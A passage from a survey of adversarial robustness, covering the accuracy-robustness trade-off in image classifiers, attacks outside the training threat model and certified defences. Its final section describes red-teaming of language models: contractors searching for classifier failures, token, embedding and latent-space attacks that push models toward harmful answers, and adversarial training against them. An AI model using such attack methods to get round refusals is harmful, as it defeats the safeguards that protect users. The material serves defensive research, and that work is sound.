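The proxies seem to distort the CIFAR-100 figure. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure Bunzel gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 would be much lower, since the similar WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on that dataset. The gap of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

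The measured accuracy gap on ImageNet may understate the true gap, because the reference figures come from an older training recipe. One robust model beats its reference by 0.39 points, possibly because it was trained with a better recipe.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

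With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training can therefore increase accuracy by using the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This changes each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on the average of these features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

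Combining the features more cleverly does not get round the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard error of at most δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The bound follows from two kinds of input that look the same. After the attack, a positive input with a correct strong feature has a positive strong feature and weak features that follow the negative class's bell curves. So does an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, 95% of positive inputs look like this, while only 5% of unaltered negative inputs do. If the classifier answers "positive", it is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the unaltered ones. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 95/5 = 19 times the standard error. It is at most 19% with 1% standard error, 76% with 4%, and 95% with 5%, which is the accuracy the strong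 feature achieves alone.

More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks on subsets of different sizes. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full data sets. If a shortage of data alone caused the loss of accuracy, more images should have reduced the loss, although it could still shrink with far more images than these data sets contain.

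### A task in which more data is enough

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task without this permanent conflict between robustness and accuracy. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The entries of μ have a typical size of 1, and each entry of an example contains noise with standard deviation σ. Even when σ is as large as a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example (x, y) is enough to build a linear classifier, with weights yx, that has an error of at most 1% on unperturbed inputs.

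These weights contain the example's noise as well as μ, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit every noisy weight. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. An unaltered input's score for the correct class averages about d, and the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, which is roughly εdσ/√n as long as noise dominates the weights. The attack therefore fails when n is well above ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d.

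Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, robust accuracy is close to the 50% achieved by always giving the same answer. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, robust learning at a fixed ε needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, which is 55 times as many for CIFAR-10 images and 388 times as many for 224 × 224 colour images.

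The result depends on the kind of data. If every feature takes only two values, a classifier can first round each input to the nearer value, which removes the need for extra data. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding this step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network in the paper fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes how much the quantity of training data matters. These findings explain low robust accuracy better than they explain lost clean accuracy. In the two-cloud task, a classifier with enough examples has both robust and clean accuracy.

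### Are the classes in real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image data do not force a trade-off between the two. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, compared with a usual perturbation budget of 0.031. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three faulty examples.

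They then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an input by at most r. The altered input is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other, so choosing the nearest class is always correct. (At exactly r from both, their construction needs the classes to be slightly farther apart to avoid a tie.)

| | Assumption about the data | With unlimited data |
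|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Classes overlap, and the budget can reverse the weak features | The trade-off remains |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two noisy clouds whose centres differ by more than the attack can undo | An accurate, robust classifier can be learned |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes never come within twice the budget of each other | A perfect robust classifier exists |

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they look, because samples from the Tsipras task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair among 50,000 examples almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the attacker's budget of 0.06. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when their distributions overlap everywhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while their measurements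 concern finite data sets.

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.51% of unaltered test images. An ordinary network scored 100% on the training images and 93.81% on the test images. The robust network fit the training images almost as well as the ordinary one, so nearly all of its extra test errors came from failing to generalize to new images.

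Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this failure with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under attack from 46.63% to 49.01%. Part of the drop in accuracy is therefore avoidable, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still more than 7 points lower than with ordinary training.

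### Fragile features that really do predict the label

The weak features in the Tsipras task carry real information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain similar features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an allowed change can destroy or reverse that correlation.

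In one experiment, they train a network on images that appear to be mislabelled. They take a picture of a dog, for example, choose another class such as "cat", and alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. The altered picture still looks like a dog, but it goes into the new training set with the label "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and test it on normal, correctly labelled images.

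The new network reached good accuracy on the normal test set. It did so even when every original class had one fixed new label, so that everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network should have learned nothing useful about real cats from meaningless noise, so the small adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. The result also supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share such patterns.

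In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images was somewhat robust. When they used an ordinary network to create the images instead, the new network had almost no robustness.

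In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both experiments. In the second, ordinary training on the supposedly robust images gave 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training under their attack. They conclude that the images still contain non-robust features.

They also argue that many adversarial examples do not use features of the data. To identify these, they tested each altered image on four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. If the other networks' predictions barely change, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. On an ordinary network, a sizable share of the examples with small budgets were bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly used shared features.

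After a flip, crop, rotation or colour change, about 86% of examples designed not to transfer returned to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

This difference affects how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust. A network should lose no accuracy when it gets rid of bugs, but it gives up real information when it stops using a fragile feature. This can happen even if Yang and colleagues are right that a perfect robust classifier exists. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, current networks may still get their high accuracy from fragile features, and adversarial training removes those features before the network has found equally good replacements.

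### What robust networks gain

Robust networks also respond to images in ways that make more sense to people. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that pixel. For ordinary networks the plots looked like noise, while for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond rescaling and clipping them for display.

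They then ran PGD with far larger budgets than in training, such as an ℓ∞ budget of 32 levels instead of 4 for CIFAR-10. The altered images often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the original when it was not. Blending the original with the altered image gave a smooth transition between classes, similar to those that GANs produce.

These results fit the training objective, which rewards a network for ignoring small changes that people also ignore. They are also evidence against gradient masking, because following the gradient produces meaningful changes. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, with no systematic test of how people judge them, and Tsipras and colleagues describe their gradient experiments as exploratory.

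### Methods that narrow the gap

One way to recover clean accuracy is to combine a robust network with a standard one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and others, does this without further training and has the highest clean accuracy Bunzel reports in the main CIFAR-10 category, 95.23%.

Simply averaging the two networks' outputs would not be enough. Suppose there are two classes, and on an attacked image the robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 while the standard network gives it 0.01. The average is 0.355, so the mixture is wrong. Giving the robust network three-quarters of the weight raises this to 0.53. But on a clean image where the robust network gives the correct class 0.3 and the standard network gives it 0.99, the same weights produce 0.47, so the mixture is wrong even though the standard network is right. MixedNUTS combines the outputs nonlinearly, which can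 help if the robust network's confidence indicates when to trust it. Using the mixture still requires running both networks, and a fair test has to attack them together.

Other methods change the training itself. Wang and colleagues weaken the attack on the most fragile images and add a consistency term. For this term, they blend two altered versions of an image and train the network so that its prediction for the blend mixes its predictions for the unattacked versions in the same proportion. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their method had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. An earlier consistency method had already achieved most of this gain, with 83.42% and 47.72%. The clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' method is still more than 9 points below the 93.02% that Bunzel lists for a standard ResNet-18.

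*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of clean accuracy when a model is trained on a range of perturbation budgets, with extra weight on unaltered images. One ResNet-18 had 92.77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 80.58% at a budget of 2/255 and 44.85% at 8/255. That would avoid almost all of the loss of clean accuracy while keeping most of the robustness of PGD training. The result still needs to be confirmed with an attack designed for this method.

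More data can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy, even without labels. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits methods that use unlabelled images with improving the trade-off between the two. Wang and colleagues explain this theoretically with the two-cloud task, where a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the unlabelled ones well enough to learn from them. About √d unlabelled examples then close the gap between ordinary and robust learning.

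The trade-off is not fixed, since the current CIFAR-10 record holder has higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2017 network. But its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best standard model.

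## Which changes does adversarial training leave open, and what can be proved?

Adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy for robustness to the changes in its threat model. The training objective does not cover other changes, such as larger perturbations, perturbations bounded in a different norm, rotations of the image or patches stuck on it.

### A larger budget or another norm

Training for a small budget leaves a network weak against larger ones. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one attack at one strength. They scored a network against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths and taking that sum as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained on that attack. Against ℓ∞ attacks, a network trained with a budget of one level scored 46.4, and one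 trained with a budget of 16 levels scored 89.1.

Changing the type of attack can do more damage. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains image classifiers on one attack and tests them against 12.

| Accuracy under attack | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on small warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.51% | 90.04% | 83.31% |
| ℓ∞ | 58.39% | 7.57% | 1.45% |
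| ℓ2 | 81.71% | 83.95% | 77.58% |
| Small warps (StAdv) | 43.49% | 5.27% | 69.81% |
| Colour changes | 67.82% | 33.91% | 13.43% |
| Simulated snow | 83.31% | 89.30% | 81.50% |
| Worst of all 12 for each image | 13.20% | 0.51% | 1.04% |

The ℓ∞-trained network resists ℓ2 attacks well, but the ℓ2-trained network fails against ℓ∞ attacks. Unequal budgets could explain this, since the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

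In the last row, the attacker picks the most damaging attack for each image. The ℓ∞-trained network averages 61.67% accuracy over the 12 attacks and scores at least 30.75% on each, but its accuracy in this test is only 13.20% because different attacks succeed on different images.

### Rotations, patches and weather

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scales, rotates and shifts every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and finds that none of the resulting images stays within the usual norm budgets, although they look much like the originals to a person.

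Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% against those attacks but only about 9% when the attacker could shift an image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30°. Adversarial training hardly helped against these shifts and rotations, since an ordinary network's accuracy was 5.9%.

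Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that PGD and other methods that follow the gradient also cannot reliably find the worst rotation. Tramèr and Boneh instead searched through all small rotations and translations, which was feasible because only three numbers vary (two shifts and an angle). Engstrom and colleagues found that training on randomly transformed images gave relatively little robustness, while training on the worst transformations and combining predictions for several transformed copies of the input helped much more.

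A visible patch can change a small area of an image by any amount. On a 224 × 224 image, a 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of the pixels. If each of the patch's 7,500 colour values changes by half the range, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 43, and each value changes by 32 times the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels. So training within that budget gives no reason to expect resistance to the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) instead tries to detect patches by passing features from an image network to simpler classifiers such as logistic regression. It notes that most networks fine-tuned in earlier work generalized poorly.

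Natural corruptions such as blur, fog and snow involve no attacker, and *RobustBench* ranks models on them separately. The snow in the table, however, comes from an attack that optimizes the snowflakes, and it lowers accuracy by less than two points on all three networks. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their fog, snow and other distortions had little effect on classifiers, while optimized snow caused confident errors even with fainter flakes. Blur may behave differently from snow. *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that were not used in training, and reports better results for its own method, which combines several learners. But it compares robust models only with each other, so we cannot infer from these results whether adversarial training itself helps with blur.

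### Can one network resist several attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another, so training on more kinds may not make a model robust to all of them. Their proof uses the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 reverses the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. With a budget of 2, it can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features, which is about 300, by only 2.

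| Classifier relies on | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.86% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, and one that always answers "positive" already achieves this. After the ℓ∞ attack, positive inputs have the strong feature of their own class and the weak features of the negative class. Negative inputs have the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack flips their strong feature. Any answer the classifier gives to such an input is therefore wrong for one of the two groups.

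Rotations and shifts conflict with ℓ∞ robustness in a similar way. Suppose the features form a grid. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them changes nothing. But a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can hide the strong feature in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions loses the feature that resists ℓ∞ attacks.

Real images may not contain such a strict conflict, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on two attacks at once. For each image, their "max" strategy trains on whichever attack raises the loss more, and their "avg" strategy trains on both.

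| CIFAR-10 network | Worst of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Worst of ℓ∞ and rotation-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "Avg" strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| "Max" strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy. If robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks did not conflict, a network could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 alone, so the remaining shortfall is about 5 points. The networks fitted all their training images even under attack, which suggests that part of this shortfall is a failure to generalize. The time spent on attacks grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

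On MNIST, joint training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks led to gradient masking. The network's first layer learned to filter out pixel values below 0.3, the most an ℓ∞ attack could change any pixel. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack cannot raise them above this threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient for those pixels is zero below the threshold, so PGD does not find these changes. Attacks that used no gradients reduced accuracy to 52%.

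An attacker can also mix the types, for example by applying half of the allowed rotation to an image and then using half of the ℓ∞ budget. This lowered the "max" network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than choosing the better one.

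### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Training on a list of attacks does not help if the attacker uses one that isn't on the list. Kang and colleagues averaged each network's scores on six attacks outside the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models: ℓ1 changes, elastic warps, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern.

| Training on 100 ImageNet classes | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six attacks |
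|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, length 2,400 levels | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training carries over to other attacks to some extent, since every adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one. But raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 32 levels improves the ℓ∞ score while lowering the average on the other attacks. This change would raise a network's rank on a leaderboard that tests only ℓ∞ attacks. The best network, which was trained on ℓ2 attacks, is only about half as robust as networks trained for each attack.

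*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. The worst case includes attacks at full strength, so it depends on the maximum strength the benchmark allows.

Newer results have not closed this gap. The 2025 paper on evolving adversaries proposes continuing to train a network as new attacks appear, with a regularization term to preserve its robustness. Adding the term to the initial ℓ∞ training raised the worst-of-12 accuracy from 13.20% to 15.97% at the best setting, but a stronger term lowered it to 13.81%. Talluri points out that such training offers no guarantee against attack types it has not covered, and reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on current models under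 several norms. This result comes from a single-author preprint, but its direction agrees with the other benchmarks.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tries to cover unforeseen attacks with one broader threat model, the set of all changes that a person would not notice. Nobody can write this set down, so the paper approximates it with LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of a neural network:

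$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where φ(x) is the list of rescaled activations for image x. Slightly shifting a picture changes its pixels a lot but may change these activations little. The paper reports that training on attacks within this distance generalizes to attack types the network has not seen. The approximation depends on a neural network, though, which can also be fooled by adversarial changes. And the threat model excludes visible patches by design.

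### What a proof has to show

Let the lead of the correct class be its logit minus the highest other logit. A network is robust on an image if this lead stays above zero for every allowed change. An attack only searches for a change that makes the lead negative, while a proof needs a positive lower bound on the lead over all allowed changes.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Complete verifiers find it exactly but can take exponential time. Incomplete verifiers compute a looser bound more quickly, so they can fail to certify an image on which the network is robust.

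### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's layers altogether. They start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often gives when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

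Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For p_A = 0.99 it is 2.326, and for p_B = 0.01 it is −2.326, a difference of 4.652. With σ = 0.5, the radius is (0.5/2) × 4.652, or about 1.16.

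The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to fool among all those with the same p_A. With two classes, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change δ. Moving the centre of the noise towards that boundary lowers the probability of class A to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves this probability at Φ(0.326), about 63%, so the answer stays the same. The probability falls to 50% at length 1.16. For any other classifier with the same p_A, the probability is at least as high after a change of the same length. The bound is tight because no one can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

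For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence limit, with at most a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, this limit is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Prediction needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the procedure abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can therefore cause an abstention by finding a change within the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even.

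On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered clean accuracy from 67% for the model used at 0.5 to 57% at 1.0 and 44% at 3.0. The base classifier has to be trained on noisy images because the inputs it classifies for the vote are also noisy.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it reports 44.3% at radius 0.75 and 8.52% at radius 2, the latter with σ = 0.25. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, certifying radius 2 at that noise level would require p_A to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, which no practical number of samples could establish. The certificate must therefore rely on something besides the votes on noisy inputs, so the figures are not directly comparable with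 those from plain smoothing.

### Passing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) does analyse the layers. It replaces each input value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes a range for every unit in the next layer.

Suppose an image has two values, 0.5 and 0.2, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The first value then lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. A layer computes their sum a and their difference b:

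$$a = x_1 + x_2 \in [0.5,\, 0.9], \qquad b = x_1 - x_2 \in [0.1,\, 0.5].$$

Both ranges are positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. Let a be the logit of the correct class and b the logit of the other. The smallest value of a − b that these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so IBP cannot certify the image. But a − b equals 2x₂, which is never below 0.2, so the network is robust. The IBP bound is too loose because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, and no single input produces both. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

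Certified training makes the network suit the bound. It puts the worst-case leads from IBP into the cross-entropy loss, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. Most recent methods use a weighted combination of the two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Some bounds are tighter than IBP, but networks trained with them have consistently done worse. Melis and colleagues explain this by citing Jovanović and others, who found that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimize.

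### How much accuracy can be certified?

Melis and colleagues replace the PGD term with distillation. They train a student network to give the same probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones, while the IBP term keeps the student easy to verify. Teacher and student have the same seven-layer design, so comparing them shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a certificate at a given perturbation budget.

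| CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher's zeros mean that the verifier failed to finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Attacks may still fail on some images.

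At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is about 6 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack. Only 0.85 points of this gap come from images that AutoAttack could not break and the verifier could not certify. The other 5.3 points are a real loss of robustness, and clean accuracy also falls by almost 20 points. Keeping its intervals narrow prevents the student from combining features in some of the ways the teacher can. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on IBP on Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the network became too hard to verify.

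The AutoAttack record is much higher than any of these figures, but the model that set it is far larger and was trained on far more data. Certified training has not been scaled up as much.

Limiting the network's slope, as in a Wasserstein critic, also makes certification possible. If no logit can change by more than the size of the input change, and the top logit leads every other by more than twice the budget, then no change within the budget can alter the answer. This check needs only one pass through the network. SortNet, a network built this way, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the student's 35.84%, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which proposes a rival distillation method, also ranks slope-limited networks first at this budget. At 2/255, the student does better,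 with 65.08% to SortNet's 56.94%.

Slope-limited networks used to be difficult to enlarge. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and report up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier slope-limited networks at a budget of 1. These networks' certificates are deterministic, so they have no sampling error, unlike those from smoothing.

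### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within the norm and radius it was proved for. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, so a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 1 does not cover all of them. It also does not cover most rotations or patches, which usually have an ℓ2 length much greater than 1.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. Researchers count only correct answers toward certified accuracy, which they can do because test images have labels. For a new image without a label, the same calculation shows only that small changes will not alter the answer, which may already be wrong.

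Most proofs treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round every result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates that account for this rounding. Verifiers can also be faulty. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

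## Does training against worst-case inputs work for language models and game-playing agents?

Adversarial training on images uses a norm to define which changes the model must withstand, but no norm does this well for text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Changing "now" to "not" can alter a single token and reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase can replace almost every token. A limit on the number of changed tokens therefore allows some changes that should alter the model's response and excludes many that shouldn't.

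Tokens are also discrete. PGD can change a pixel value by a fraction of a level, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attacker has to search through combinations of tokens. Ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 give about 10⁴⁵ possibilities. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial example with R2D2, a method by Mazeika and others that searches for adversarial text during training. Ten PGD steps on continuous inputs take 20 passes.

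### People as the attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used no norm to limit the adversarial inputs and let people write whatever they liked. They were interested in systems where a single failure could be catastrophic, and chose a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and no one may be injured in the new sentence. A classifier scores each proposed sentence and rejects those in which someone seems to be injured.

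Contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier accepted, and a second language model paraphrased them to produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that suggested word changes. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. On average, contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes for the original and 26 for the final one.

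Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mainly old ones that training had missed, and they tended to be less blatant. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, so the contractors' times partly reflect how they searched.

On ordinary stories, each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious examples. Adversarial training therefore did no visible harm there, but the counts were too small to show an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the low miss rate to a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless examples. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the language model could propose another sentence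 after each rejection. A filter this strict would not suit a system that has only one acceptable answer to give.

### Attacking text, embeddings or activations

Most later work trains the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, and automates the search. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer, and let f_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives y in response to x. The attack looks for

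$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in T} \; \log f_\theta(\hat y \,|\, x+\delta),$$

where T is the set of allowed changes. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta^*) + \log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on good answers to harmless requests, since otherwise it could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. The attack raises only the second term, not the whole loss, so this is not exactly a minimax problem and Danskin's theorem does not apply directly.

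In R2D2, T consists of short token sequences added to the request. To save computation, R2D2 updates each attack only once every several training steps.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. **Embedding attacks** adjust these numbers with PGD, just as an image attack adjusts pixels. The continuous adversarial training (CAT) of Xhonneux and colleagues limits the change to each token's embedding to at most 5–10% of the average embedding length. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so the attack usually can't be typed as text.

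Their other method, CAPO, needs no harmless examples, because it compares the model with a copy f₀ from before training. It minimizes

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta^*)}{f_0(y\,|\,x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta^*)}{f_0(\hat y\,|\,x)}.$$

The quantity h measures how much training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer towards the refusal. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which multiplies the odds of the refusal by e², about 7.4. Any further shift raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. A smaller β sets a higher target and produced more robust but less useful models in the experiments.

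**Latent adversarial training** applies the attack deeper in the network. Split the model into early layers a, which turn a request into internal activations, and later layers b, which turn those into an answer. With L for the loss, the targeted version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(b(a(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta \; L\big(b(a(x)+\delta^*),\, y\big).$$

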